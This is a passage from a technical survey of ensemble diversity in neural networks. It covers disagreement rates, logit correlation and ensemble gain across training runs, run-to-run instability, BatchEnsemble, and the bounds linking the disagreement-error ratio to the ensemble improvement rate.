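$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y,\bar f)\big]=\text{noise}+\underbrace{\frac1m\sum_i\ell(y^*,f_i^\circ)}_{\text{average bias}}+\underbrace{\frac1m\sum_i\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_i^\circ,f_i)\big]}_{\text{average variance}}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1m\sum_i\ell(\bar f,f_i)\Big]}_{\text{diversity}}$$

Here ℓ is the loss, y* is the best possible prediction, f_i is model i's prediction in one training run, f_i° is its average over all training runs, and f̄ is the ensemble's prediction. The first three terms add up to the members' average loss, so diversity is the expected gain from ensembling. It equals the members' average loss when the ensemble's prediction is treated as the truth, so measuring it requires no labels.

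The decomposition holds only if the ensemble's prediction is the one with the smallest average loss to its members. For squared error this is the ordinary mean, and for log loss it is the geometric mean, or equivalently the average of the logits. Wood and colleagues claim only that combining predictions this way makes the diversity term independent of the labels, not that it performs best.

Independent runs of one recipe all have the same average prediction f_i°, so combining them leaves the bias unchanged and all the gain comes from lower variance. Models of different kinds can have different average predictions, so combining them can also reduce bias. This fits the results of Ying and colleagues, whose best ensembles mixed different kinds of model.

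Averaging the predictions of n independent runs gives an expected squared error of noise plus bias plus variance divided by n. A second run therefore removes half of the variance, and an unlimited number of runs would remove all of it. Accuracy doesn't have to follow this pattern, but in Summers and Dinneen's networks it comes close. They measured both the correlation between two averages of n runs and the accuracy gained by combining them. If the error above some floor is proportional to 1/n, this gain should be 1.82/n points.

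| Networks in each ensemble | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured gain (points) | 1.82 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 1.82/n | – | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

If this pattern continued, averaging an unlimited number of runs would raise accuracy by about 3.6 points over a single network, to about 93.6%. The remaining errors, on more than 6% of images, would come from the training recipe rather than from any particular seed.

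A more diverse ensemble is not necessarily better, because its error also depends on its members' bias and variance. Wood and colleagues trained ensembles of small networks on handwritten digits, with either 20 or 100 hidden units per network. The ensembles of 20-unit networks were considerably more diverse but performed worse, because their members had higher bias and variance. Whether the gain from averaging grows with the disagreement rate is a separate, empirical question.

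### Why accuracy has no label-free version

Wood and colleagues prove that no such formula exists for accuracy, whatever rule is used to combine the models. In a two-class task, for example, one network might answer cat and the other dog. The combined model has to choose one of the two, say cat. The networks' mean accuracy on this image is ½, while the ensemble scores 1 if the photograph shows a cat and 0 if it shows a dog. The gain is therefore either +½ or −½. The networks' outputs are the same in both cases, so the gain can't be calculated from the outputs alone.

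One proposal is to measure the effect directly, as the members' average error minus the ensemble's error. This difference is the ensemble gain as defined for accuracy, and it can be negative.

Ortega, Cabañas and Masegosa (2021), in *Diversity and Generalization in Neural Network Ensembles*, instead bound an ensemble's loss from above by α times the difference between the members' average loss and a diversity term. For squared error, α is 1 and the bound is exact. For the error rate of a vote, α is 4 and the diversity term is the variance across members of whether each one errs. Computing that variance again requires labels.

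For a pair of networks, the factor of 4 makes the bound useless. The variance is ¼ on an input where exactly one network errs, so the diversity term is u/4. The average error is J + u/2, so the bound is 4J + u, which is always larger than the average error. For the running pair, the bound is about 29%, while each network alone has an error of 10%. The bound is more informative for large ensembles in which only a small fraction of the members err on any one input. If 10% of the members erred on each input, the bound would be 4%.

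One can still estimate the gain in accuracy without labels by assuming that the averaged probabilities are correct. For each input, take the averaged probability of each network's answer, and subtract the mean of these two values from the averaged probability of the ensemble's answer. If the averaged probabilities are (0.30, 0.40, 0.30) and the networks choose the first and third classes, the estimated gain is 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10. This depends on calibration, much as estimating error from disagreement does. It also can't show that averaging lowered accuracy, because the ensemble always chooses the class with the highest averaged probability, so the estimate is never negative.

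### Interpreting a gain near zero

Two identical networks have a gain of zero, but a gain near zero can have other causes.

If the networks rarely disagree, redundancy is the obvious explanation for a small gain in accuracy, since averaging can only change answers on which they differ. The gain in log loss may still be sizable if the networks differ in confidence.

Two models can also disagree often without their average resolving the disagreements any better than chance. Summers and Dinneen's linear classifiers disagreed on 5.5% of images, but averaging them gained only 0.06 points, or about one extra correct answer per hundred disagreements, compared with about 17 for the running pair. When only the initial weights differed, the linear classifiers disagreed on 0.5% of images, and averaging lowered accuracy by 0.004 points. If these classifiers disagree mainly on near-ties, as seems likely,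 the margins there contain little information about which class is correct. Disagreements in which both networks are wrong also add nothing to the gain unless the average finds the correct class.

The remaining explanation is that one network is so confident that it decides nearly every case. Multiplying all the logits of one network in the running pair by 10 would not change its accuracy, the disagreement rate or the logit correlation, but the average would follow that network on nearly every image. That network is right on half of the images where exactly one of the two is right, so q would be about ½, r would be about 0, and the gain of 1.8 points would nearly disappear. Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues illustrate a milder version with an ensemble of four networks, where the one with the largest logits mostly determines the averaged logits.

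Counting how often the average gives each network's answer when the two disagree reveals this problem without any labels. For two runs of the same recipe, the average should match each network about half the time. If it almost always matches one, dividing that network's logits by a constant so that its confidence matches the other's, and averaging again, will show whether the pair has anything to gain. The check is also useful when the gain is positive. If one network is 92% accurate, the other is 88% accurate, and the average gives the better network's answer on every image, the formula reports a gain of 2 points even though the average is identical to using the better network alone.

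## How training choices change the three measures

The two ResNets in the running pair differ only in their initial weights. Summers and Dinneen trained 100 ResNet-14 networks under each of seven conditions and found that the three measures barely changed between conditions. Pairs that also differed in data order and augmentation were about as far apart as pairs that differed only in initial weights, and so were pairs that differed only in a graphics chip's rounding.

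| What differs between runs | Disagreement rate | Logit correlation | Ensemble gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 10.7% | 0.872 | 1.82 |
| Data order | 10.6% | 0.871 | 1.81 |
| Augmentation | 10.7% | 0.872 | 1.83 |
| cuDNN arithmetic | 10.5% | 0.873 | 1.76 |
| Data order and cuDNN | 10.6% | 0.871 | 1.80 |
| Data order, augmentation and cuDNN | 10.7% | 0.871 | 1.84 |
| Everything | 10.7% | 0.871 | 1.82 |

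Any one source of diversity produces the whole effect, rather than adding its own share. The run-specific part makes up about 13% of the variance in the logits. If four sources contributed equally and independently, each would add about 3%, and two networks that differed in only one source would have a logit correlation near 0.97.

### One changed bit

Summers and Dinneen looked for the smallest change that would still produce this much diversity. They changed one weight in the first layer to the next number that a 32-bit format can represent, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313, and kept everything else in training the same. The accuracies of the changed and unchanged networks differed by 0.18 points after one pass through the data, 2.3 points after two and 10.4 points after three. Both networks ended at about 90% accuracy. Across 100 networks that each had a different weight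 changed, the disagreement rate was 10.6%, the logit correlation 0.874 and the ensemble gain 1.82 points, practically the same as with entirely new initial weights.

Summers and Dinneen call this sensitivity instability. They leave a full theory to others, but a simple calculation shows how it can arise. Suppose two copies of a network see the same batches and their weights differ by a small amount δ. Each training step moves the weights against the slope of the loss, and the slopes at the two points differ by about λδ, where λ is the curvature of the loss in that direction. With learning rate η and no momentum, the difference after one step is

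$$\delta_{t+1}\approx(1-\eta\lambda)\,\delta_t$$

The difference shrinks if the curvature is positive and the learning rate is not too large, and it grows at every step if the curvature is negative. A difference of 10⁻¹⁰ that grows by 10% per step reaches 1 after about 240 steps, which is less than three passes through CIFAR-10 at the batch size that Summers and Dinneen used.

A linear classifier trained on log loss has no directions of negative curvature, so small differences cannot grow in this way. In the experiment, changing one bit in a linear classifier changed none of its test predictions. Adding one hidden layer brought the instability back, though not always to its full extent.

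| Network and dataset | Disagreement after a one-bit change | Disagreement when everything differs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, CIFAR-10 | 0.0% | 5.5% |
| One convolutional hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | 6.4% | 12.7% |
| One fully connected hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | 23.4% | 24.9% |
| ResNet-14, CIFAR-10 | 10.6% | 10.7% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 0.30% | 0.56% |
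| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 20.6% | 20.7% |

The result therefore holds for the deeper networks on harder images, but a one-bit change accounts for only about half of the disagreement on MNIST and in the shallow convolutional network. Where the result holds, the rows in the first table are similar because any source of randomness that alters the weights produces at least as much diversity as a one-bit change, and a one-bit change already produces nearly all of the diversity.

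### When in training chance matters

The first passes through the data do not seem to decide which solution a network reaches. Summers and Dinneen trained 100 networks identically for some number of passes, then let one source of randomness vary. Even when the networks shared the first 50 of 500 passes, the standard deviation of their final accuracy was nearly as high as when the randomness varied from the start. It fell only gradually as the shared period grew longer.

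Jordan measured disagreement directly by repeating his experiment with one weight changed slightly at different points in training. The earlier he made the change, the more the network's predictions differed from those of an unchanged copy. In short runs, the changed and unchanged networks disagreed on 7.0% to 7.5% of images, compared with about 8.5% for networks with different seeds. In runs of 128 passes, the two figures were almost equal. This is consistent with a small difference needing time to grow.

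Once a network has trained long enough for this, more training changes the three measures in different ways. Summers and Dinneen trained ResNet-14 networks for between 50 and 2,000 passes with all sources of randomness varying:

| Passes through the data | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement rate | 11.4% | 10.8% | 10.7% | 10.7% | 11.2% |
| Logit correlation | 0.922 | 0.909 | 0.889 | 0.871 | 0.828 |
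| Ensemble gain (points) | 1.54 | 1.71 | 1.78 | 1.82 | 2.08 |

As training continues, the logit correlation between networks falls steadily, while their disagreement rate hardly changes. Correlation alone would therefore make the networks seem to diverge more than their predictions do. The extra training probably makes the networks more confident, so the order of the wrong classes varies more between runs.

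Depth changes the disagreement rate a great deal, but mostly through accuracy:

| Network on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | Disagreement rate | Disagreement-error ratio | Logit correlation | Ensemble gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-10 | 86.1% | 13.6% | 0.98 | 0.911 | 2.13 |
| ResNet-14 | 90.0% | 10.7% | 1.07 | 0.871 | 1.82 |
| ResNet-18 | 94.9% | 4.8% | 0.94 | 0.808 | 0.75 |

The disagreement rate falls by almost two thirds from ResNet-10 to ResNet-18, but the disagreement-error ratio stays close to 1, and averaging two networks removes 15% to 18% of the errors at every depth. Weight decay also affects disagreement much more than the ratio. When Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained their ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 without weight decay, disagreement rose from 5.7% to 8.4%, but accuracy fell from 94.0% to 91.6% and the ratio rose only from 0.95 to 1.00.

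### Studies that rank the sources differently

Bhojanapalli and colleagues, however, found that some sources of randomness affect disagreement more than others. They trained five copies of a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 for each combination of fixed and varying sources. On a CPU, copies disagreed on 8.0% of images when every source varied. Fixing the order and augmentation of the data lowered this only to 7.9%, while fixing the initial weights lowered it to 5.7%. On a GPU, copies still disagreed on 3.7% of images when all of these were fixed, because of variation in the chip's arithmetic alone.

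This conflicts with the first table, where networks with the same initial weights but different data order, augmentation and arithmetic disagreed as much as networks that shared nothing. Differences in arithmetic alone produced 10.5% disagreement, compared with 10.7% when everything differed. The drop from 8.0% to 5.7% was measured on only five copies, but it is about ten times the spread that Bhojanapalli and colleagues report, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

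Fort and colleagues also found that initial weights had a larger effect than data order, though data order added more at higher learning rates. Short training could explain this difference, since they trained their smaller CIFAR-10 networks for 40 passes or fewer over the data. In Jordan's replication, when networks trained for one pass, varying a single source of randomness gave 25% to 40% less variance in accuracy than varying all three. After 64 passes, the standard deviation was 0.158 points when only the initial weights varied and 0.160 when all three sources varied, with 4,000 runs of each.

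Training length can't explain the result of Bhojanapalli and colleagues, who trained for 450 passes. One difference is that they raised the learning rate to its maximum over 15 passes, while Summers and Dinneen took three. A slower increase might preserve the effect of shared initial weights for longer. Whatever the cause, the two results suggest that the degree of instability depends on the training recipe, so one should measure it rather than assume that a one-bit change produces as much diversity as a new seed.

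Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, studied the variance of accuracy rather than disagreement. They covered five tasks, including image classification, text classification and predicting which protein fragments bind to immune molecules, and trained 200 networks for each source of randomness. Initial weights and data order had similar effects, each generally less than half the variance that came from resampling the dataset. (Jordan cites this study as finding that data order matters more, but Bouthillier and colleagues describe the two as on par.)

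Resampling the dataset changes the test examples as well as the training data, and Bouthillier and colleagues found that the limited size of the test set explains most of the resulting variance. Their larger figure for data therefore does not mean that new training data changes a network's answers more than a new seed does.

### Variations on one solution

A cheaper way to get several networks is to take them all from one training run. Fort and colleagues compared such networks with separately trained ones. Some of their variants were checkpoints, copies saved at different times during training. They made others from a finished network in four ways:

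- moving all the weights some distance in a random direction
- switching off random units, as in dropout
- drawing each weight from a bell curve fitted to its recent values in training
- drawing all the weights together, along the main directions in which they had recently moved.

The predictions of all these variants stayed close to those of the run they came from, while the predictions of separate runs were far apart.

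Comparing these methods by disagreement rate alone would be misleading, because damaging a network also makes it disagree with the original. Fort and colleagues therefore plot each variant on a diversity-accuracy plane, with its accuracy a on one axis and its disagreement with a reference network, divided by its error rate 1 − a, on the other. A useful variant has high diversity without a loss of accuracy.

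They also draw two curves for comparison. The upper curve is the disagreement of a network whose errors are independent of the reference network's. The lower curve describes a noisy copy, which repeats the reference network's answers but switches each one to a random other class with probability p. If the reference has accuracy a*, the copy is right when it keeps a correct answer or happens to switch a wrong one to the correct class:

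$$a=a^*(1-p)+\frac{(1-a^*)\,p}{C-1}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad d=p=\frac{(C-1)(a^*-a)}{Ca^*-1}$$

For ten classes and a reference network with 90% accuracy, the two curves pass through these points:

| Accuracy of the variant | Diversity of a noisy copy | Diversity with independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 1.89 |
| 85% | 0.38 | 1.56 |
| 80% | 0.56 | 1.39 |

A noisy copy can become more diverse only by becoming less accurate. The pair in the running example has a diversity of 1.07 at 90% accuracy, while a noisy copy with the same accuracy would have a diversity of 0.

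Fort and colleagues found that variants made from one solution lost accuracy as they gained diversity, though they did better than a noisy copy. Separate training runs combined accuracy and diversity better on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with a larger advantage on harder datasets and for more powerful networks. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100, small disturbances mostly changed answers that were already wrong. The variants fit a model in which correct answers change with probability p and wrong answers with probability p^0.22, so if 1% of the correct answers change, about 36% of the wrong ones do too.

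The plane only shows how far each variant is from one reference network, so several variants could all be far from the reference but close to one another. To check this, Fort and colleagues also measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence among five networks from each method. On images of house numbers, which were not in the networks' CIFAR-10 training data, the divergence was 0.384 for separate runs, 0.153 for checkpoints from one run, and between 0.034 and 0.155 for the sampling methods they report.

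Fort and colleagues constructed a path through weight space between two trained networks. Accuracy stayed nearly constant along the path, but the predictions changed. Networks with similar accuracy can therefore compute different functions even when such a path connects them.

### Sharing a start or sharing weights

Fort and colleagues also tested a method that raises and lowers the learning rate in cycles and collects a network from each cycle, using a ResNet-18 and three cycles of 50 passes. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, networks from different cycles of one run were more alike than networks from separate runs. They suggest that the shared initial weights are responsible. This explanation is compatible with the one-bit experiment, because the later cycles start from a trained network rather than from random weights, and a network that has trained for a long time tends to change less with further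 training.

Starting from the same pretrained model can have a much stronger effect, as it did for Ying and colleagues' brain-activity models. But it doesn't guarantee agreement. Lockfisch and colleagues' medical classifiers also started from a shared pretrained model, and in some settings they still gave conflicting answers on many images.

BatchEnsemble, a method from 2020, goes further and shares most of the weights among the members of an ensemble. Each layer has one weight matrix W, and member i multiplies it entry by entry by a matrix made from two short lists of numbers, r_i and s_i:

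$$W_i = W\circ r_i s_i^{\top}$$

For network i, BatchEnsemble multiplies the entry in row a and column b of the shared weight matrix W by the a-th number in r_i and the b-th number in s_i. For a layer with a 512 × 512 weight matrix, four separate networks need about 1,049,000 weights. BatchEnsemble needs about 266,000, which is 1.6% more than a single network.

Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, tested whether the members still differ. They trained ensembles of four small fully connected networks on MNIST. The members of an ordinary ensemble disagreed substantially, while the BatchEnsemble members had a disagreement rate close to zero, and the cosine between their weights was close to 1. On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18, the results were similar:

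| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Divergence between members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 3.4% | – |
| Ordinary ensemble | 95.2% | 0.7% | 0.037 |
| Dropout left on at test time | 93.6% | 2.1% | 0.022 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 3.2% | 0.002 |

BatchEnsemble was slightly less accurate than a single network and about as miscalibrated. The divergence between its members was about a twentieth of that in an ordinary ensemble.

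Zamyatin and colleagues also prove that BatchEnsemble can reach only a vanishingly small part of the sets of weights that separate networks can reach. This is weaker evidence than their measurements, because even that small part can contain networks with very different predictions. The measurements are also limited, because they come from networks trained for 75 passes through the data, while the original BatchEnsemble study reported better results with wider networks and 250 to 375 passes. Zamyatin and colleagues suspect that much of that improvement came from larger networks rather than from ensembling, but they haven't yet measured diversity in those settings.

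### Making runs agree on purpose

Diversity is a problem when retraining should leave a system's answers unchanged. Summers and Dinneen offer two ways to reduce it without extra training. The first is a snapshot ensemble, which averages the outputs of networks saved during a single run, one each time the learning rate falls to zero before restarting. They used five cycles of 100 passes through the training data. Two snapshot ensembles from separate runs disagreed on 6.1% of images, against 10.7% for single networks. Averages of two independent networks disagreed on 6.9% and averages of three on 5.5%, so by this measure averaging five snapshots reduced disagreement more than averaging two independent networks but less than averaging three.

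Their other method is test-time augmentation, which averages one network's outputs over altered copies of each test image. With 162 shifted and mirrored copies, the disagreement rate between runs fell to 6.9%. Combining this with snapshots lowered it to 4.6% and raised accuracy to 92.0%, for a disagreement-error ratio of about 0.58. Unlike extra depth, these methods make the runs' answers more alike than their accuracy alone would explain. They also need more computation for every prediction.

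Methods meant to reduce variation between runs do not always help. Snapshots brought no benefit on MNIST, and in a small language model they reduced disagreement but made the average predictions worse. On CIFAR-10, changing the momentum, switching to the Adam optimizer and limiting the size of each gradient all left the variation as high as before.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues use a version of co-distillation that trains two networks at the same time, with a loss that penalizes the KL divergence between their outputs. Either network can then be kept. On CIFAR-100, disagreement between networks kept from separate training runs fell from 26.8% to 17.7%. Accuracy rose from 73.3% to 76.6%, but this explains only part of the drop in disagreement, because the disagreement-error ratio also fell from 1.00 to 0.76. On ImageNet, the ratio fell from 0.63 to 0.49. Training two networks takes twice as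 much compute, but only one has to run afterwards.

### What makes runs more different

Training choices that lower accuracy equally can produce different amounts of diversity. Jordan found that removing data augmentation and removing 80% of the training images each lowered the average accuracy of his CIFAR-10 networks to about 87.5%. Yet the variance of accuracy between runs was 3.5 times as high without augmentation. Large ensembles reached 91.2% without augmentation and 89.8% with fewer images, gains of about 3.7 and 2.3 points over single networks.

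The learning rate can also matter, especially at the end of training. Johnson and Zhang (2023), in *Inconsistency, Instability, and Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Network Training*, separate the effect of the seed from that of the training data. They define inconsistency as the expected KL divergence between two networks trained on the same data. Their instability, which differs from the sensitivity Summers and Dinneen describe, is the KL divergence between the average outputs of networks trained on one dataset and the average outputs of networks trained on another.

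To estimate both on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they trained eight networks on each of four separate sets of 4,000 images. When they kept the learning rate constant until the end, higher rates raised inconsistency but hardly affected instability. The last few batches moved the weights around at random, and a higher rate made these movements larger. Letting the learning rate decay, or averaging the weights over recent steps, removes most of this noise. (The average of eight networks still contains some seed-specific variation, so the estimates of instability are probably somewhat too high.)

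In Summers and Dinneen's recipe, which decays the learning rate to zero, the effect was small and in the opposite direction. Lowering the maximum rate from 0.40 to 0.10 raised disagreement between networks with different initial weights from 10.7% to 11.7%.

Training on different images also adds some disagreement, as in Jiang and colleagues' experiments. Ying and colleagues found that changing part of the architecture or the pretrained model can add more. Whether such mixtures make better ensembles also depends on the members' accuracy.

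### Comparing two recipes fairly

Suppose a ResNet-14 and a ResNet-18 disagree on 9% of images. That is less than the 10.7% between two ResNet-14 runs, so it might seem that the change of architecture made no difference. But two ResNet-18 runs disagree on only 4.8%. A fair comparison needs several runs of each recipe and three averages: the disagreement within recipe A, within recipe B, and between the two. The excess disagreement is

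$$\Delta=D_{AB}-\frac{D_{AA}+D_{BB}}{2}$$

In this made-up example it is 9 − 7.75, or 1.25 points.

This quantity has an exact meaning. Let h^A_k(x) be the share of recipe A's runs that give answer k on input x, and h^B_k(x) the same share for recipe B. Two runs of A agree on x with probability equal to the sum of the squared shares, and a run of A agrees with a run of B with probability equal to the sum of the products. Substituting these gives

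$$\Delta=\frac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\sum_k\big(h^A_k(x)-h^B_k(x)\big)^2$$

The excess is zero only if the two recipes give each answer at the same rate as each other on every input. If 90% of A's runs and 60% of B's runs call an image a cat, and the rest call it a dog, the disagreement is 18% within A, 48% within B and 42% between them. The excess is 9 points, because the average disagreement within the recipes is 33%, even though a run of B disagrees less with a run of A than with another run of B.

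A positive excess does not show that the two recipes learned different features, because the shares also differ when one recipe is more accurate. It helps to compare recipes that reach similar accuracy, as in Jordan's example.

A similar correction for logit correlation divides the average correlation between the recipes by the square root of the product of the two within-recipe correlations. This removes the run-specific part and leaves the correlation between the common parts. If the correlation is 0.87 within each recipe and 0.80 between them, the common parts have a correlation of about 0.92. For ensemble gain, one can compare a mixed pair's gain with the average gain of the two kinds of same-recipe pair.

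The runs should differ in everything that a new user of the recipe would vary. Bouthillier and colleagues show why for accuracy. If k runs share an arbitrary choice, such as one data split or one set of tuned settings, their results are correlated, with correlation ρ. The variance of their average follows the same formula as the averaged errors of correlated models, so adding runs shrinks only part of it. With ρ = 0.2, fifty runs give about as precise an average as five independent ones. In the paper's experiments, averaging up to 100 runs that differed only in initial weights was at best about as precise as averaging two full repetitions with new tuning. Varying everything except the tuning was much better, and 100 such runs took 21 hours of computation, compared with 1,070 when each run was tuned anew.

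Runs of different recipes should not share seeds unless the runs in every comparison do. If the first runs of recipes A and B start from the same weights, they may agree more than other pairs, as in the experiment by Bhojanapalli and colleagues.

### How uncertain the averages are

Ten runs make 45 pairs, but these are not 45 independent measurements, because each run belongs to nine of them. If one run is unusually poor, all nine of its disagreement rates will be high. A simple model writes the disagreement between runs i and j as an overall average, plus a contribution from each run with variance σ_u², plus a remainder with variance σ_w² that is specific to the pair. For R runs, the variance of the average over all pairs is

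$$\frac{4\sigma_u^2}{R}+\frac{2\sigma_w^2}{R(R-1)}$$

Suppose the disagreement rate has a standard deviation of 0.3 points across pairs, and half that variance comes from the individual runs. With ten runs, which form 45 pairs, the standard error of the average is 0.10 points. Treating the pairs as independent gives 0.045 points, less than half the correct value.

One can estimate the uncertainty without this model by resampling runs rather than pairs. The jackknife leaves out one run at a time, recalculates the average from the remaining pairs, and derives the standard error from how much the result changes:

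$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{R-1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R}\big(\bar D_{(-i)}-\bar D_{(\cdot)}\big)^2}$$

Here D̄₍₋ᵢ₎ is the average without run i, and D̄₍·₎ is the mean of these R values. The bootstrap repeatedly draws R runs with replacement and recalculates the average. A run drawn twice would form a pair with itself and have zero disagreement, so the average must leave out such pairs. With ten runs, they would make up about a tenth of the pairs and lower an average of 10.7% to about 9.6%.

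To test whether the excess disagreement between two recipes could be due to chance, one can shuffle the recipe labels among the runs and recalculate Δ for each arrangement. With five runs of each recipe, there are 126 ways to split the ten runs into two groups of five, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/126, or about 0.008. With three runs of each, there are only ten ways, so the p-value cannot be below 0.1.

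Resampling runs covers only the randomness of training, so a claim about new images also requires resampling the images.

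## When disagreement predicts a larger ensemble gain

When networks disagree more, averaging their predictions can correct more errors, but it can also make more correct answers wrong. Researchers have tried for decades to find out when more disagreement leads to a larger ensemble gain.

### Ten statistics and a weak link

Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, compared ten measures of classifier diversity. All ten use only whether each classifier is right or wrong on each example, so their "disagreement" measure, unlike the disagreement rate, ignores examples on which two classifiers give different wrong answers.

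The table gives all ten for the pair used as the running example. It uses estimates from the ResNet-56 networks, which suggest that exactly one network is right on 9.55% of images and both are wrong on about 5.2%.

| Statistic | What it measures | Running pair |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | Share of examples on which exactly one of two classifiers is right | 0.096 |
| Double fault | Joint error rate | 0.052 |
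| Correlation | Correlation between the two lists of right and wrong answers | 0.47 |
| Q statistic | (ab − cd)/(ab + cd), where a and b are the shares both right and both wrong, and c and d the shares where only one is right | 0.90 |
| Interrater agreement | Agreement beyond chance; the same as error consistency for two equally accurate classifiers | 0.47 |
| Kohavi-Wolpert variance | Variance of right and wrong among the classifiers, averaged over examples | 0.024 |
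| Entropy | How evenly the group splits into right and wrong, from 0 to 1 | 0.096 |
| Difficulty | Variance across examples of the share of classifiers that are right | 0.066 |
| Generalized diversity | Chance that one classifier is right when another is wrong | 0.48 |
| Coincident failure diversity | How many of the others are right, on examples that at least one classifier gets wrong | 0.65 |

For three equally accurate classifiers, all the statistics except Q and coincident failure diversity carry the same information, because each is a linear function of the average disagreement.

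Kuncheva and Whitaker tested how well the statistics predict the success of a majority vote. They ran four experiments, which became steadily more realistic.

| Classifiers | Rank correlation with the success of voting (ignoring sign) |
|---|---|
| Simulated answers, with every pair in a group equally dependent | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Every possible pattern for three classifiers that are each right on 18 of 30 examples | 0.51 to 0.74 |
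| Three simple classifiers, each using some of ten measurements of breast tumors | 0.17 to 0.38 |
| Nine classifiers with resampled training data or random weights | 0.08 to 0.30 on average |

One of the 563 patterns in the second experiment shows why the link weakens. All three classifiers are right on 7 examples, exactly two are right on 10, and only one is right on 13. The majority vote is right on 17 of the 30 examples, while each member is right on 18. In a different group, all three could be right on 3 examples, two on 22, one on 1 and none on 4. Each member could again be right on 18, but the vote would be right on 25. The average disagreement is 51% in both groups, because an example that two of the three classifiers get right adds as much disagreement as an example that only one gets right, even though the vote is correct only on the first kind.

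With real classifiers, differences in accuracy make the link between disagreement and ensemble gain even less clear. In the tumor experiment, groups with more joint errors improved slightly more over their best member, contrary to expectation. Weaker classifiers may make more errors that a vote can correct. The improvements were also small, which makes them hard to predict.

Kuncheva and Whitaker concluded that looking for diverse classifiers is sensible, but they doubted that any of the ten diversity statistics helps in building an ensemble. They recommended Q to anyone who needs such a statistic, because it is easy to calculate and equals 0 when the classifiers' errors are independent.

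### Comparing both quantities with the error rate

A gain of one point is large for a classifier with 2% error and small for one with 40% error. Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, therefore measure the gain as a share of the errors. With ē for the members' average error rate and e_vote for the error rate of their majority vote, the ensemble improvement rate is

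$$\text{EIR}=\frac{\bar e-e_{\text{vote}}}{\bar e}$$

Averaging the outputs of the pair in the running example lowers the error from 10% to 8.2%, an improvement rate of 0.18. Theisen and colleagues relate this rate to the disagreement-error ratio (DER). Their theory covers votes among classifiers drawn from a distribution, such as all the runs a training recipe could produce.

Voting can make things worse. Suppose 49% of the runs are perfect and the other 51% all err on the same 10% of images. The average error rate is 5.1%, but the vote errs on all of those images, so its error rate is 10%. To exclude such cases, Theisen and colleagues assume a condition they call competence. If W is the share of runs that err on an example, then for every t between 0 and ½,

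$$P\left(t\le W<\tfrac12\right)\;\ge\;P\left(\tfrac12\le W\le 1-t\right)$$

The condition requires, for instance, that examples on which 30% to 50% of the runs err be at least as common as examples on which 50% to 70% err. On held-out data, it held for almost all the image, text and tabular tasks tested, but failed slightly on two small language tasks.

A vote among competent classifiers is never worse than their average, so the improvement rate is at least 0. For C classes, Theisen and colleagues also prove that

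$$\text{DER}\;\ge\;\text{EIR}\;\ge\;\frac{2(C-1)}{C}\,\text{DER}-\frac{3C-4}{C}$$

The disagreement rate is an upper bound on the ensemble gain because a vote can beat one of its members only on examples where it and that member give different answers. A randomly chosen run differs from the majority answer no more often than it differs from another random run.

For the lower bound, note that the vote can be wrong only where at least half of the runs are wrong. Competence implies that the share of such examples is at most twice the joint error rate. More disagreement at the same accuracy means fewer joint errors:

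$$J\le\frac{2(C-1)}{C}\left(\bar e-\frac d2\right)$$

Doubling this and rearranging gives the lower bound.

For ten classes and the running pair's ratio of 1.07, neither bound is informative. The upper bound is 1.07, but an improvement rate can't exceed 1. The lower bound is 1.8 × 1.07 − 2.6 = −0.67, but competence already guarantees a rate of at least 0. The lower bound rises above 0 only when the ratio passes 26/18, or about 1.44. Independent runs of one recipe rarely have a ratio that high, since a run errs about as often as it disagrees with another. The highest ratio in Bhojanapalli and colleagues' five datasets was 1.11. With two classes, the lower bound is the ratio minus 1, so it becomes informative once the ratio passes 1.

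Even knowing the joint error rate would not make the bound useful, because twice the estimated 5.2% is 10.4%, slightly more than the error rate of a single network.

### The measured relationship

The measured relationship is much tighter than the bounds. Theisen and colleagues varied the size of their models, for example by widening a ResNet-18 or adding leaves to decision trees. In six of eight settings, the improvement rate was close to a linear function of the ratio, with a correlation of at least 0.96. In the other two, both on a small thyroid dataset, the correlation was about 0.8.

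Random forests (groups of decision trees) and classifiers built on random features had clearly different lines on the same dataset. A ratio measured on one kind of model therefore can't be used to predict the size of the gain for another, though it can rank versions of the same kind by expected gain.

Summers and Dinneen's ResNet-10, ResNet-14 and ResNet-18 follow the same pattern. Ranking them by ratio gives the same order as ranking them by the share of errors that averaging removes, though three networks are little evidence.

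The ratio and the improvement both depend heavily on how closely the members fit their training data. Theisen and colleagues trained ensembles of five ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with many widths and batch sizes. Every ensemble with a ratio below 1 consisted of interpolating networks, which get all their training examples right. Interpolating ensembles also improved much less than the others. In classifiers built on random features, both the ratio and the improvement peaked when the model was just large enough to fit its training data, then fell as the model grew.

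Fine-tuned language models are an extreme case because they are large and their training sets are small. Theisen and colleagues combined 25 copies of BERT on each of seven text tasks, and the ratio was below 1 and the improvement small on all of them. In random forests, by contrast, each tree stops growing once it fits its training data, so the ratio and the improvement stay at their highest level.

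### Forecasting a large ensemble from a few runs

In a follow-up, Kim, Theisen and colleagues (2024), in *How many classifiers do we need?*, replace the factor of 2 in the argument above with a measured quantity. They call it polarization:

$$\eta=\frac{P(W>\tfrac12)}{\mathbb{E}[W^2]}$$

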